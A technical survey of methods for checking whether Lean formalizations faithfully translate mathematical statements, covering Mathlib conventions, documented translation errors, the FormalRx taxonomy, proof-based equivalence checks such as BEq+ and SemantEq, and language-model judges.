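Ma illustrates the last convention with the step function H, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 from zero onwards. H jumps at 0 and has no derivative there, but `deriv H 0 = 0` is true in Lean. The faithful way to write "f′(0) = 0" is `HasDerivAt f 0 0`, which means the derivative exists and equals 0.

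These conventions sometimes make a statement correct without a hypothesis it would ordinarily need. Wang and colleagues illustrate a missing hypothesis with a theorem that assumes `a * 1/b = 1` for real numbers a and b and concludes that a = b. They consider it flawed because it does not require b to be nonzero. But in Lean the left side would be 0 if b were 0, which would make the hypothesis false, so the theorem already excludes that case and is correct as written. A reader who applies only the conventions of ordinary mathematics can therefore report an error that isn't there, as well as miss a real one.

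Library definitions can also be narrower than the words they appear to translate. Mathlib's `HasSum` requires a series to have the same sum in every order of its terms, which for real numbers is equivalent to absolute convergence. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges in the usual sense but has no sum under `HasSum`. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate statements from university textbooks. One translation used `HasSum` where the source assumed only ordinary convergence, which made the theorem weaker. Two language models and two of three human reviewers accepted the translation, and the error was found only in a later check with Lean.

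### Three documented cases

The most instructive cases in *Beyond Compilation* combine several of these mechanisms. The first two come from an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search the library and run its drafts through Lean. Reviewers graded each translation from 0 to 10, and a grade of 9 or higher counted as faithful.

One source statement concerns a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices that is "closed under products and inverses (i.e., a matrix group)", and asks for a proof that G contains the identity matrix. In simplified form, the agent's translation was:

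```lean
theorem one_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

The usual proof takes any matrix A in G, notes that A⁻¹ is also in G, and multiplies them to get the identity. This requires A to have an inverse, which is implicit in the source. Now let G contain only the zero matrix. In Lean, G is nonempty, closed under products because 0 · 0 = 0, and closed under inverses because Mathlib sets the inverse of the zero matrix to zero. But G does not contain the identity (for n ≥ 1), so the Lean statement is false.

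The translation follows the English almost word for word, which may be why the reviewers disagreed about it. They graded it 10, 5 and 2, and the two language models used as judges gave it 6 and 10. Adding the hypothesis that every matrix in G is invertible would fix the translation. Declaring G to be a subgroup in Mathlib's sense would instead make the theorem trivial, because Mathlib's definition of a subgroup already requires it to contain the identity.

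The loop example comes from complex analysis. A logarithm of an analytic function g on a region Z of the complex plane is an analytic function G with g(z) = e^G(z). The source claims that g has a logarithm exactly when two conditions hold: g is never zero on Z, and g takes every loop in Z to a loop that one can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent translated the second condition as:

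```lean
∀ x : ↑Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g (x : ℂ)) (g (x : ℂ)),
    Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

This means that for every loop γ there is some loop γ₀ that can be shrunk to a point. The loop γ does not appear again, and nothing requires γ₀ to be its image under g. The condition therefore always holds, because γ₀ can be the constant path, which never leaves its starting point. A second mistake is that the shrinking takes place in the whole complex plane instead of the plane without zero. Every loop in the whole plane can shrink to a point, so the condition would have excluded nothing even if γ₀ had been the image of γ.

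Because the translation makes the second condition trivially true, the theorem becomes the false claim that g has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero. On the plane without zero, the function g(z) = z is never zero but has no logarithm, because a circle around the missing point goes once around zero. A prover that tested only the complete theorem would fail to prove it and would not locate the fault, whereas a very short proof of the second condition would reveal it. All three reviewers rejected this translation, with grades of 5, 4 and 3.

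Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model that worked without tools, made the error about counting groups. A group is a set with an operation that satisfies certain rules, and two groups are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their elements. The number of commutative groups with n elements, up to isomorphism, is a product of partition numbers, which count the ways to write a whole number as a sum. For example, there are two such groups with four elements, because 4 = 2² and 2 can be written as 2 or as 1 + 1.

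The model's statement was supposed to count the group structures on `Fin n`, Lean's standard type with n elements. Mathlib writes an isomorphism from this type to itself as `Fin n ≃* Fin n`, which does not name the operations. Lean looks them up automatically, and it found the default multiplication on `Fin n`, which is multiplication modulo n. The statement therefore compared the default multiplication with itself instead of comparing different group structures, so all structures counted as isomorphic and the count was 1. The resulting theorem equates the product of partition numbers with 1, which is false for n = 4.

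Reading the code is a poor way to catch this kind of error, because the code looks right. One has to make Lean display the operations it filled in. In a related error, the GPT-5.2 agent wrote a statement that required an isomorphism between a group and the integers modulo 2p under multiplication. Those integers form a group under addition, but under multiplication 0 has no inverse, so no group is isomorphic to them. Most of the human reviewers accepted the translation, and a later check in Lean confirmed that it was wrong.

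### The FormalRx taxonomy

Wang and colleagues classify errors by which part of the statement is wrong, whereas the classes above describe what happens to the claim. Their approach is more useful to someone who has to correct the statement. They examined about 2,000 faulty translations by hand, grouped the errors, and revised the groups until new examples rarely required a new group. The final 28 categories fall into three divisions: semantic (S), constraint (C) and implementation (I).

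| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Logical structure (S1) | quantifier too strong; quantifier too weak; wrong logical connective |
| Mathematical objects (S2) | wrong type of object; function; operator; exponent; coefficient or constant; index; order relation |
| Mathematical concepts (S3) | infinity; extreme values; size of a set; integration and differentiation; geometry |
| Limits on variables (C1) | positivity; other bounds; domain; any other limit |
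| Ranges (C2) | shifted range; range of the wrong size |
| Premises (C3) | missing; redundant; incorrect |
| Conclusion (C4) | any other error in the conclusion |
| Helper definitions (C5) | any error in a supporting definition |
| Implementation (I1, I2) | truncated arithmetic; missing or misplaced parentheses |

Many errors fit more than one category, so the scheme gives an error's nature priority over its location. If a translator replaces "if and only if" with "implies" in a conclusion, the error belongs under logical connectives, not conclusions. The categories for premises, conclusions and helper definitions include any errors the more specific categories leave out, which is the basis for claiming that the scheme covers every error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unusual errors may still not fit it well. For instance, the implementation categories cover truncated arithmetic but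 not the inverse of a singular matrix, so the matrix example would probably count as a missing premise.

Errors in the same category can also have very different effects. "Wrong logical connective" includes both the vacuous hypothesis about distinct integers and an equivalence written as a one-way implication. A translator can tell from the label what to repair, but not whether an existing proof of the statement has any value.

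Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors from the taxonomy into correct Lean statements to produce training data. Of 70,832 corrupted statements, 56,673 (80%) compiled. Most of the failures came from outdated syntax or clashes between definitions, so the type checker caught few of the inserted mistakes. The same model then checked the labels, which left 52,521 examples. Missing premises were the largest category, at 13.8%. This figure reflects which errors Claude inserted, so the share among translators' mistakes may differ.

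Classifying an error is much harder than detecting one. On the held-out examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 for detection but only 0.48 for classification. A smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on their own data also scored 0.88 for detection, but 0.71 for classification.

The FormalRx Challenge at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used the same 28 categories. Entrants had to judge whether a Lean statement matched its source, locate any error, classify it and write a corrected version. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) describes an entry that combined a language model with fixed rules for recognizing particular symbol substitutions. The entry scored 0.73 for detection and 0.77 for correction but only 0.34 overall, so it presumably did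 much worse at locating and classifying errors.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) uses a coarser division into four questions: whether each symbol refers to the right concept, whether each formal statement matches its sentence, whether the formalization includes every claim in the source, and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The third question matters most for longer texts, where a translator can leave out a sentence even if it translates all the others correctly.

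### False and ambiguous sources

A false or trivial formal statement can be an accurate translation of a false or trivial source. Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four textbooks and later flagged 18 as defective. Nine are false as written, seven lost necessary context when they were extracted, and two use the term "matrix group" without defining it.

One of the false statements says that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset of X (one that comes arbitrarily close to every point) and X is Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods. The Hausdorff condition should be on Y instead. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both copied the error into Lean in nearly the same words. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, gave one translation a score of 4 and the other a 10.

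Two other statements, about the compactness of a product X × Y, are false when X is empty and Y is not compact, because the product is then empty and therefore compact. GPT-6 Astra translated them literally, while Claude Opus 5.5 added the assumption that both spaces are nonempty. GPT-5.2 accepted the literal versions and rejected the repaired ones, but for a false statement about angles of rotation it accepted the repair and rejected the literal version. Zhang and colleagues don't count a literal translation or a minimal repair as a translation error. That is reasonable when evaluating translators, but a repair hides the mistake from someone checking the textbook.

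A source statement can become trivial when it is taken out of context. One flagged statement, without the rest of its chapter, just restates the definition of conditional convergence, so a faithful translation has an immediate proof. A suspiciously easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the source as well as the Lean code.

An ambiguous source can have several defensible translations that are not equivalent. Ma uses the integral sign as an example. With limits a and b, ∫ f(x) dx can mean a Riemann integral, which adds up thin vertical strips under a curve, or a Lebesgue integral, which measures how much of the domain has function values above each height. It can also mean an integral whose sign depends on the order of a and b, an integral over a set, or, if the upper limit varies, a function. Without limits, it usually means an antiderivative, for which Mathlib has no separate definition.

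For most functions in a calculus course the Riemann and Lebesgue integrals agree. They differ for the claim that the integral of sin(x)/x from 1 to infinity exists, which has at least two Lean translations:

```lean
-- the integrals from 1 to b approach a limit c as b grows
∃ c : ℝ, Tendsto (fun b : ℝ => ∫ t in (1:ℝ)..b, Real.sin t / t) atTop (𝓝 c)

-- the function is Lebesgue integrable from 1 to infinity
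IntegrableOn (fun t : ℝ => Real.sin t / t) (Set.Ici 1)
```

The limit version is true because the positive and negative parts of the curve increasingly cancel, but the Lebesgue integrability version is false because it requires the total area to be finite when all parts count as positive, and that area is infinite. If a translator simply writes Mathlib's integral over the whole range, Lean will accept a proof that the integral is 0, Mathlib's default value for non-integrable functions, although the limit is about 0.62.

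Context usually shows which integral an author meant, but readers do not always use it. In one translation that Zhang and colleagues tested, the agent used Lebesgue integrability where the textbook was discussing the Riemann integral. Most of the human reviewers accepted the translation, but two language models later reviewed it and classified it as a translation error.

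## Using the prover to compare and test statements

Lean can compare two formal statements, but not a formal statement with an English sentence. It can also show that a statement is false or that its hypotheses contradict each other. Each result is a proof that anyone can recheck, though it is harder to decide what the proof implies about faithfulness.

### BEq and BEq+

An equivalence check compares a candidate translation with a reference statement by trying to prove each from the other. Lean has a stricter built-in test, definitional equality, which holds when two expressions become identical after Lean unfolds definitions and computes. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so for a natural number n, `n + 0` is definitionally equal to `n` but `0 + n` is not, even though the difference is mathematically unimportant.

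*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a looser test called BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence). To test whether the candidate follows from the reference, BEq assumes the reference, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and searches for a proof of the candidate. It first tries `exact?`, which searches the library and the available assumptions for a result that settles the goal. If that fails, a language model proposes several short proofs (16 in the main evaluation). These may use only eleven tactics (`apply`, `cases'`, `constructor`, `exact`, `exact?`, `ext`, `have`, `intro`, `intros`, `rw` and `use`), which can introduce variables, take hypotheses apart, rewrite with equations and apply known results. The direction succeeds if Lean accepts a proof that uses the reference. BEq then swaps the two statements and repeats the search.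 The statements count as equivalent if both directions succeed.

Here is one direction for a pair that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration, slightly adapted:

```lean
theorem reference {H : Type*} [Fintype H] [Group H]
    (h : Even (Fintype.card H)) : ∃ x : H, x⁻¹ = x ∧ x ≠ 1 := by
  sorry

theorem candidate {H : Type*} [Fintype H] [Group H]
    (h : Fintype.card H % 2 = 0) : ∃ x : H, x⁻¹ = x ∧ x ≠ 1 := by
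  have h' : Even (Fintype.card H) := Nat.even_iff.mpr h
  exact reference h'
```

Both theorems state that a finite group with an even number of elements has a non-identity element that is its own inverse. The proof rewrites "leaves no remainder when divided by 2" as "even" and then applies the reference theorem. It needs no group theory. Liu and colleagues restricted the tactics because people usually recognize an equivalence quickly, so a real equivalence should have a short proof.

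One test of BEq used 200 translations of ProofNet problems, 70 of which experts considered equivalent to the reference. BEq accepted 51 of the 70 and none of the others. Its precision (the share of accepted translations that are equivalent) was therefore 100%, and its recall (the share of equivalent translations that it accepts) was 72.86%. Definitional equality alone accepted only 8 of the 70. Taking a vote over 16 language model judgments of each translation gave a higher recall, 85.71%, but a precision of only 70.59%.

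Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, replaced the language model with a fixed sequence of tactics. The resulting check, BEq+, runs on an ordinary processor without random sampling. An earlier version of their paper, *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), describes the sequence. BEq+ first runs `exact?` and accepts the result only if it uses the other theorem. If this fails, it tries to match the other theorem's conclusion to the goal with `apply` or `convert`. It must then prove that theorem's hypotheses and any remaining differences between the conclusions, which it attempts with `tauto` (propositional logic), `simp_all_arith!` (simplification and linear arithmetic), `noncomm_ring` (algebraic identities) and `exact?` again. If that also fails, it derives the other theorem's conclusion as a separate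 fact and tries to prove the goal from it with the same tactics.

Other researchers have built variants. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translation between proof assistants, also uses a fixed sequence of tactics so that its scores are reproducible. *ProofBridge* (2025) tries definitional equality first and, if that fails, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to find a limited kind of proof.

### Why the proof must use the other statement

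The rule about using the other statement is needed because any two provable statements are equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Mathlib contains proofs of both, so a prover asked to derive one from the other can ignore the assumption and cite the library. Without the rule, a test that used a sufficiently strong prover would count all theorems as equivalent.

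Looking for the name of the other statement in the proof is not enough to prevent this:

```lean
theorem reference : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := by sorry

theorem candidate : Nat.Prime 5 := by
  have h := reference
  exact Nat.prime_five
```

This proof mentions the reference and uses only tactics from BEq's set of eleven, but it doesn't need `h`. In practice, BEq is protected from such proofs largely because its search is weak, since few theorems have one-line proofs and its language model is not directed to look for such proofs.

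BEq+ is more vulnerable to false acceptances. Li and colleagues point out that it checks whether the proof uses the other statement after its first `exact?`, but not in later steps. In those steps, BEq+ inserts the other statement itself, and a closing tactic may then prove the goal from the library alone. Poiroux and colleagues reported related false acceptances and made a fix the default. *AIProver* (2026) describes a common case. Suppose the reference is "x + y = y + x for all natural numbers x and y" and the candidate is "2 + 3 = 3 + 2". The reference implies the candidate as a special case. In the other direction, automation can prove the general law without using the candidate, so the check accepts a candidate that covers only one case.

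Li and colleagues tested such failures on 100 pairs of non-equivalent statements, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them as equivalent. It accepted all 18 pairs in which one statement was the other plus an extra claim, and 13 of the 14 in which a theorem was paired with an unrelated true fact. It also accepted all four pairs in which one statement had contradictory hypotheses, since such a statement follows from anything. Half of the pairs were constructed, with added claims and partner statements that are easy to prove, and the other half was chosen to include every pair that BEq+ had wrongly accepted in a benchmark. The test therefore shows which errors BEq+ can make, but not how often it makes them on ordinary translations.

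### Missed equivalences and agreement with people

A limited search also misses real equivalences. For example, one translator might state the extreme value theorem on the interval from 0 to 1 for functions defined only on that interval, and another for functions on the whole real line that are continuous on the interval. Deriving the first version from the second requires extending a function from the interval to the whole line. A person can construct the extension easily, but a search that only rearranges and simplifies will not find it. In other cases the library lacks the connecting fact or has it in only one direction.

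Poiroux and colleagues compiled ProofNetVerif, the benchmark for measuring both kinds of error, from their own manual evaluations. Each of its 3,752 entries contains an English statement, a reference, a model's translation, and a person's verdict on whether the translation is faithful to the English. 1,142 of the translations were judged faithful. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%, compared with 100% and 30.9% for `exact?` alone. BEq+'s recall fell from 62.5% for references shorter than 115 characters to 29.6% for those longer than 165, probably because every clause of a long statement has to match.

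BEq had a recall of 72.86% on its own 200 pairs, but this does not show that BEq+ is weaker. BEq reached 67.14% on those pairs even without its language model, which helped it recognize four more equivalent pairs, so the 200 pairs were easier.

BEq+ has a recall of about half, which matters less for ranking systems than for measuring their accuracy. Across 65 combinations of model and method, Poiroux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between BEq+ scores and accuracy as judged by people, compared with 0.655 for the share of statements that compile. But GPT-4o's best accuracy on ProofNet was 23.4% by BEq+ and 45.1% by human judgment. The ranking could also become less reliable for newer models if some tend to phrase statements differently from the references.

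In *ASSESS*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that when a proof-based check fails to find a proof, it gives no indication of how close the candidate was to the reference. They propose a graded similarity measure that takes account of syntactic structure, and they provide 1,247 expert-labelled pairs for testing such measures. *AIProver* keeps the proof-based check but reports the two directions of implication separately, so in training a candidate that is provably weaker or stronger than the reference earns half the reward, while an unrelated one earns nothing.

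### Checking how the proof was made

Li and colleagues tried to solve the problem of irrelevant proofs by defining in advance which steps may connect two statements. Their relation, SemantEq, allows four kinds:

- rearranging a statement by pure logic, for example by changing the order of its hypotheses
- rewriting part of it with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, such as the one that connects "even" with "remainder 0"
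- changing variables, either by adding an unused one or by filling in a particular value for a universally quantified one
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of the conclusion or adding a hypothesis

Two statements are equivalent if a chain of such steps leads from each to the other. Filling in values and weakening lose information, so a chain that uses them may not be reversible. For example, filling in values turns "x + y = y + x" into "2 + 3 = 3 + 2", but no step in this list allows proving the general law from scratch.

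Their search program, SemantEq-Eval, looks for chains without using a language model. It then checks the proof term to see whether the proof used the other statement. It accepted none of the 100 difficult pairs. The table compares it with BEq+ on ProofNetVerif.

| Check | Pairs | Labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exact?` alone | 3,752 | original | 100% | 30.9% |
| BEq+ | 3,752 | original | 98.0% | 48.3% |
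| BEq+ | 1,303 | original | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| SemantEq-Eval | 1,303 | original | 100% | 51.4% |
| BEq+ | 1,303 | revised | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| SemantEq-Eval | 1,303 | revised | 100% | 65.6% |

The number of pairs is smaller because Li and colleagues used only those that compile in their version of Lean. They revised the labels by reviewing the pairs marked equivalent, and changed 102 of them to non-equivalent. They did not review the pairs marked non-equivalent, and 88 of the 102 came up for review because their own programs had failed to certify them. The revision was therefore bound to favour their system. The original labels give a fairer comparison, and on those the system leads by less than three percentage points.

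In a larger test, giving the prover 8.9 times as much computing time let it confirm at most three more of the 407 equivalent pairs. A stronger prover confirms more, but it also finds more irrelevant proofs. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs, it proved both directions for 43 of 104 non-equivalent pairs under one prompt and 45 under another. If the only check were whether the proofs compile, all of these pairs would have passed as equivalent.

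They therefore wrote a second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, that applies the rules to proofs from any source. With the best prompt, it accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%) and none of the 104 others. Most of the 104 are the relabelled pairs, which people reviewed partly because this program had not certified them, so the second result is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the definition. A library equation may hold only under certain conditions, and if those conditions can be proved from the library, the equation can connect statements that have little to do with each other. They restrict this in practice and describe acceptance as evidence of a faithful reformulation, not a proof of it.

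All of these programs compare a candidate with a reference. If the reference is wrong, a candidate with the same mistake passes and a faithful one usually fails.

### Choosing among candidates without a reference

If a model generates several candidate formalizations, one can compare them with each other. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that did this in Isabelle. The motivation was that GPT-4 often got a translation wrong on the first attempt but right on a later one. The share of problems with at least one correct translation in ten attempts was 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher than the share translated correctly on the first attempt.

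Their program splits each candidate into premises and a conclusion, and uses automated provers to check whether two candidates have equivalent premises and equivalent conclusions. Candidates often name their variables differently, so the program first puts them into a standard form. If the conclusion is x·y = 4, it introduces a new variable α, adds the premise α = x·y − 4, and changes the conclusion to α = 0. The conclusion then no longer contains the original variables, so the provers can compare what the premises imply about α. The program groups equivalent candidates and scores each one by the share of all candidates in its group, so those in the largest group score highest.

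The method has the same weakness as unrestricted equivalence. In one problem, the task is to find the product of 0.666… and 6. A correct translation assumes x = 2/3 and y = 6 and concludes x·y = 4, but the provers put it in the same group as "4 = 4", which leaves out the multiplication. To separate such cases, the program also translates each candidate back into English and compares the result with the source. With GPT-4, the combined method improved on the baselines by up to 7.8% and 10.7% on two sets of competition problems, so part of the gain comes from the back-translation.

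Poiroux and colleagues later tried grouping by itself in Lean, with BEq+ as the equivalence check and two small models as translators. Grouping did no better than choosing the most frequent wording, or the candidate whose wording was most similar to the rest, possibly because BEq+ misses so many equivalences that it splits the correct translations into several small groups. It was also much slower, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. The larger gain for Kimina-Autoformalizer described earlier does not show that grouping is better than a vote on wording, since that comparison did not include such a vote.

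### Tests of a single statement

Some tests need neither a reference nor other candidates. The source for this example is "If a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors":

```lean
theorem prime_divides (p a b : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p)
    (h : p ∣ a * b) : p ∣ a ∨ p ∣ b := by
  sorry
```

Here `p ∣ a` means that p divides a. The following three mistranslations all compile. The first omits `hp`, so p can be any natural number. The second has the hypothesis `(h : ∀ a b : ℕ, p ∣ a * b)`, which requires p to divide every product. The third uses the same variable for both factors, so it assumes `p ∣ a * a` and concludes `p ∣ a`.

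| Test | `hp` omitted | p divides every product | Same factor twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a counterexample | finds p = 4, a = b = 2 | finds nothing | finds nothing |
| Prove the negation | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Prove `False` from the hypotheses | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Derive the case p = 3, a = 6, b = 5 | succeeds | fails | fails |

Lean's `plausible` tactic searches for counterexamples by trying small values. This is quick, but it works only if Lean can compute whether the statement holds for those values, which rules out most of analysis and topology. Proving the negation has no such restriction but may require substantial mathematical work. A counterexample or a proof of the negation shows that the formal statement is false, which reveals a translation error only if the source statement is true.

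The version without `hp` is false, because 4 divides 2 · 2 but does not divide 2. The version in which p divides every product has no counterexample, because its hypotheses never hold. The vacuity test described earlier can expose this by proving `False` from the hypotheses. Taking a = b = 1 shows that p divides 1, which no prime does. Failing to find such a proof is weak evidence that the hypotheses are consistent. An example that satisfies all of them, such as p = 3, a = 6 and b = 5 for the faithful version, proves that they are.

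The version with the same factor twice is true and its hypotheses can hold, so it passes all these tests. Detecting it requires checking whether it can be used to prove a consequence of the intended theorem. Since 3 divides 6 · 5, the intended theorem implies that 3 divides 6 or 5, but the mistranslation does not apply because 6 and 5 are different. This test needs the same precaution as BEq, because a prover that is free to ignore the candidate can show by arithmetic that 3 divides 6 and will succeed whatever the candidate is.

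Omitting `hp` makes the statement stronger, so it still implies every correct instance. A stronger statement that is true passes every test in the table. Detecting the extra strength would require checking whether the candidate implies something that the source does not.

Poiroux and colleagues combined several of these methods when they corrected ProofNet. They searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, read every statement, and ran an automatic prover. They then read the prover's proofs, because a proof that relies on a flaw in the statement can reveal a mistake that human readers missed.

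### Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting

Mohammad and Sheikh generalized the idea of testing consequences in a method called Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting. For each source sentence, a program creates altered versions, for instance by swapping quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis. A language model then writes probes, short mathematical claims that should follow from the original but not from an altered version, or the reverse. Another model translates the probes into Lean. For each probe P and candidate F, Lean searches for up to 30 seconds for a proof that F implies P or that P implies F. The pattern of results is the candidate's fingerprint.

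The method compares this pattern with the expected one and computes a score,

E = 1 − (total weight of the probes that disagree) / (total weight of all probes).

The system accepts candidates with a score of at least 0.93, rejects those below 0.78, and refers the rest to a person. One candidate was the statement that every continuous function on an interval is uniformly continuous, which omits the requirement that the interval be closed. A probe about 1/x on the open interval (0, 1) exposed the missing condition.

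Mohammad and Sheikh report that the method detected 89.6% of altered statements while wrongly flagging 3.0% of faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a language model used as a judge detected 63.3%, and checking whether a prover could prove the statement detected 41.2%. However, they produced the altered statements with fixed rules, and the method generates its probes by making the same kinds of alteration, so it may detect a translator's own mistakes less often. On 384 translations written by a language model, they report only agreement with expert labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The method scored 0.77 and language-model judges scored 0.58, while the two experts scored 0.81 with each other. This result is more relevant, but it comes from the group that developed the method.

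A more basic theoretical problem is that if a candidate F is provable, then "F implies P" is provable exactly when the probe P is provable by itself. The extreme value theorem and its trivial version with swapped quantifiers are both provable, so a perfect prover would give them identical fingerprints. The method can separate them only because its prover stops after 30 seconds, and a probe that follows quickly from the real theorem may take longer to prove without it. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to improve the results, but for true statements, a strong enough prover would make them worse unless the method also checked how each proof used the candidate.

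The published algorithm also differs from the description. It tests only whether F implies P, never whether P implies F. If Lean derives from F a probe that should not follow from the source, the algorithm records a fault, which can expose a candidate that is too strong. If a probe should follow, the algorithm records a fault only when Lean refutes the implication. Lean cannot do this if the probe is true, so the algorithm can miss a candidate that is too weak. The experiments must have used a different algorithm, since Mohammad and Sheikh report that omitting the test of whether P implies F lowered the F1 score from 0.91 to 0.80.

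They also prove that if each probe has at least an α chance of exposing an error, then k ≥ (1/α) ln(1/δ) probes will expose it with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the prover settles every probe. In their experiments, the prover failed to settle about 7% of the probes it should have been able to prove. This lowers the guaranteed probability to 1 − δ − 0.07k, which is negative, and so gives no guarantee, for the 32 probes they normally used.

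Its prediction for a perfect prover does not match the results either. For errors in converting between types of number or object, the estimated α is 0.31. Even if only 8 of the 32 probes target such errors, the chance that all 8 miss is about 5% (0.69<sup>8</sup>), but the method missed 34% of them. One reason may be that some errors escape every probe. Another is the acceptance threshold. With 32 equally weighted probes, a candidate can disagree on two and still score 0.94, which is enough to be accepted.

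One of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples suggests that the method misses more than they recognize. The source statement is "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective", and the candidate formalization replaces the group with a monoid, a structure whose elements need not have inverses. They classify this as a difference of convention that no test of provability could detect. But the statement is false if the homomorphism's domain is a monoid. For example, addition maps pairs of natural numbers to natural numbers and sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A search for counterexamples could have found this.

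The paper also has smaller discrepancies. Its abstract attributes the 41.2% to type checking, and the benchmark's listed categories add up to 2,132 statements, not the stated 2,183. An independent group needs to confirm the 89.6% on mistakes that translators actually make before anyone uses the method to accept statements without reading them.

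## Back-translation and language models as judges

When nobody has written a reference statement, a formal statement can only be compared with the source text. Researchers either translate the formal statement back into English and compare the two English texts, or have a judge compare the original English with the Lean code. Neither method produces a proof that others can recheck, so the reliability of each has to be measured by how often it agrees with people.

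### Back-translation

A second language model receives only the formal statement and describes it in English. A person or a third model then compares the description with the source. The method relies on describing a formal statement in English being easier than the original translation. Weng and colleagues note that a formal statement always contains enough information to infer an informal one, but the reverse is not always true.

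The trivial version of the extreme value theorem has the conclusion `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. A literal back-translation is "for every point y of K there is a point x of K with f(y) ≤ f(x)", and anyone who compares this with "f attains its maximum" can see the mistake. But the second model has probably seen the real theorem many times, and the hypotheses (K is compact and nonempty, f is continuous) are exactly those of the real theorem. It may therefore write "a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum", which matches the source and hides the error. *FormalRx* (Wang et al.) lists this among the method's main weaknesses.

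Descriptive names make such a repair more likely. If the theorem is called `extreme_value_theorem`, the second model can describe it from its name alone, ignoring the quantifiers. The same can happen with a helper definition called `AttainsMax` whose body contains the swapped quantifiers. Replacing these names with neutral ones such as `T1` and `P` before the back-translation removes this clue, though the hypotheses may still identify the theorem.

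Even a literal back-translation can hide an error that comes from a library convention. In the matrix group example, both the Lean hypothesis and its English translation require G to be closed under inverses, but a description in ordinary mathematical language would omit Mathlib's convention for singular matrices.

The second model can also introduce an error. In a topology example from *Herald* (2024), the source statement is that if a product of nonempty spaces is regular (a condition on separating points from closed sets), then each space is regular. The Lean statement was correct, but the back-translation reversed the implication, and the comparison rejected the Lean statement. In another case, the comparison rightly rejected a faulty statement, but part of its reasoning concerned a condition absent from the back-translation.

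The comparison needs a rule for deciding what counts as a match. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) has a judge answer two questions before it gives a score:

- Does the back-translation imply the original?
- Does the original imply the back-translation?

A Lean statement scores 3 if it and the source imply each other. If it implies the source but the source does not imply it, it is stronger than the source and scores 2, which counts as acceptable. If it does not imply the source, it scores 1, apart from an exception for case splits. Accepting stronger statements is reasonable once Lean has checked a proof, because the original follows. It is risky when the statement still ends in `sorry`, because the stronger statement may be false. For example, the extreme value theorem without continuity would score 2 because it is stronger, but it is false. The instructions also list missing hypotheses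 among the reasons for a score of 1, although a missing hypothesis normally makes a statement stronger, which should give it a 2. The judge must also interpret "imply" informally, since any two true theorems imply each other in the strict sense.

### One verdict for the whole statement

A direct judge receives the source and the Lean code together. *MathForm* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert in Lean and logic and to ignore proofs. The model must first analyse the English, including any domain left implicit, and then examine the variable declarations and the scope of each hypothesis in the code. Finally, it must map the two onto each other in both directions, paying particular attention to the order of quantifiers, and return a yes or no with a description of any mismatch.

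The developers used this prompt to filter training data, to reward the translator and to evaluate the results. If the judge tends to miss some type of error, examples of that error stay in the training data, the translator is rewarded for making it, and the evaluation counts the resulting translations as successes.

*MechGeo* (2026), a system for Euclidean geometry, combines a judge with a mechanical check. The judge labels a statement consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent, which gives S<sub>judge</sub> a value of 1, 0.5 or 0. The second quantity, S<sub>struct</sub>, is the share of points declared in the formal version that also appear in the English problem. The total is

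F = 0.7 S<sub>judge</sub> + 0.3 S<sub>struct</sub>,

and the threshold is 0.6. A consistent statement always passes, because it already has 0.7, and an inconsistent one never does, because it has at most 0.3. A partially consistent statement passes if at least five sixths of its points appear in the problem. The developers intended the second quantity to decide only these doubtful cases. However, a statement can mention all the right points and still assert the wrong relation between them, so this rule will let some errors through.

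### Grading by components

A judge that gives a long statement one overall verdict may overlook a single wrong hypothesis. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanScorer, which grades each part of the statement separately. One model call splits the source into premises and conclusions. Another compares each part with its formal counterpart and rates it a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. Missing conditions and mathematical differences are usually major. Equivalent but differently worded expressions are minor, as are details such as an omitted function domain.

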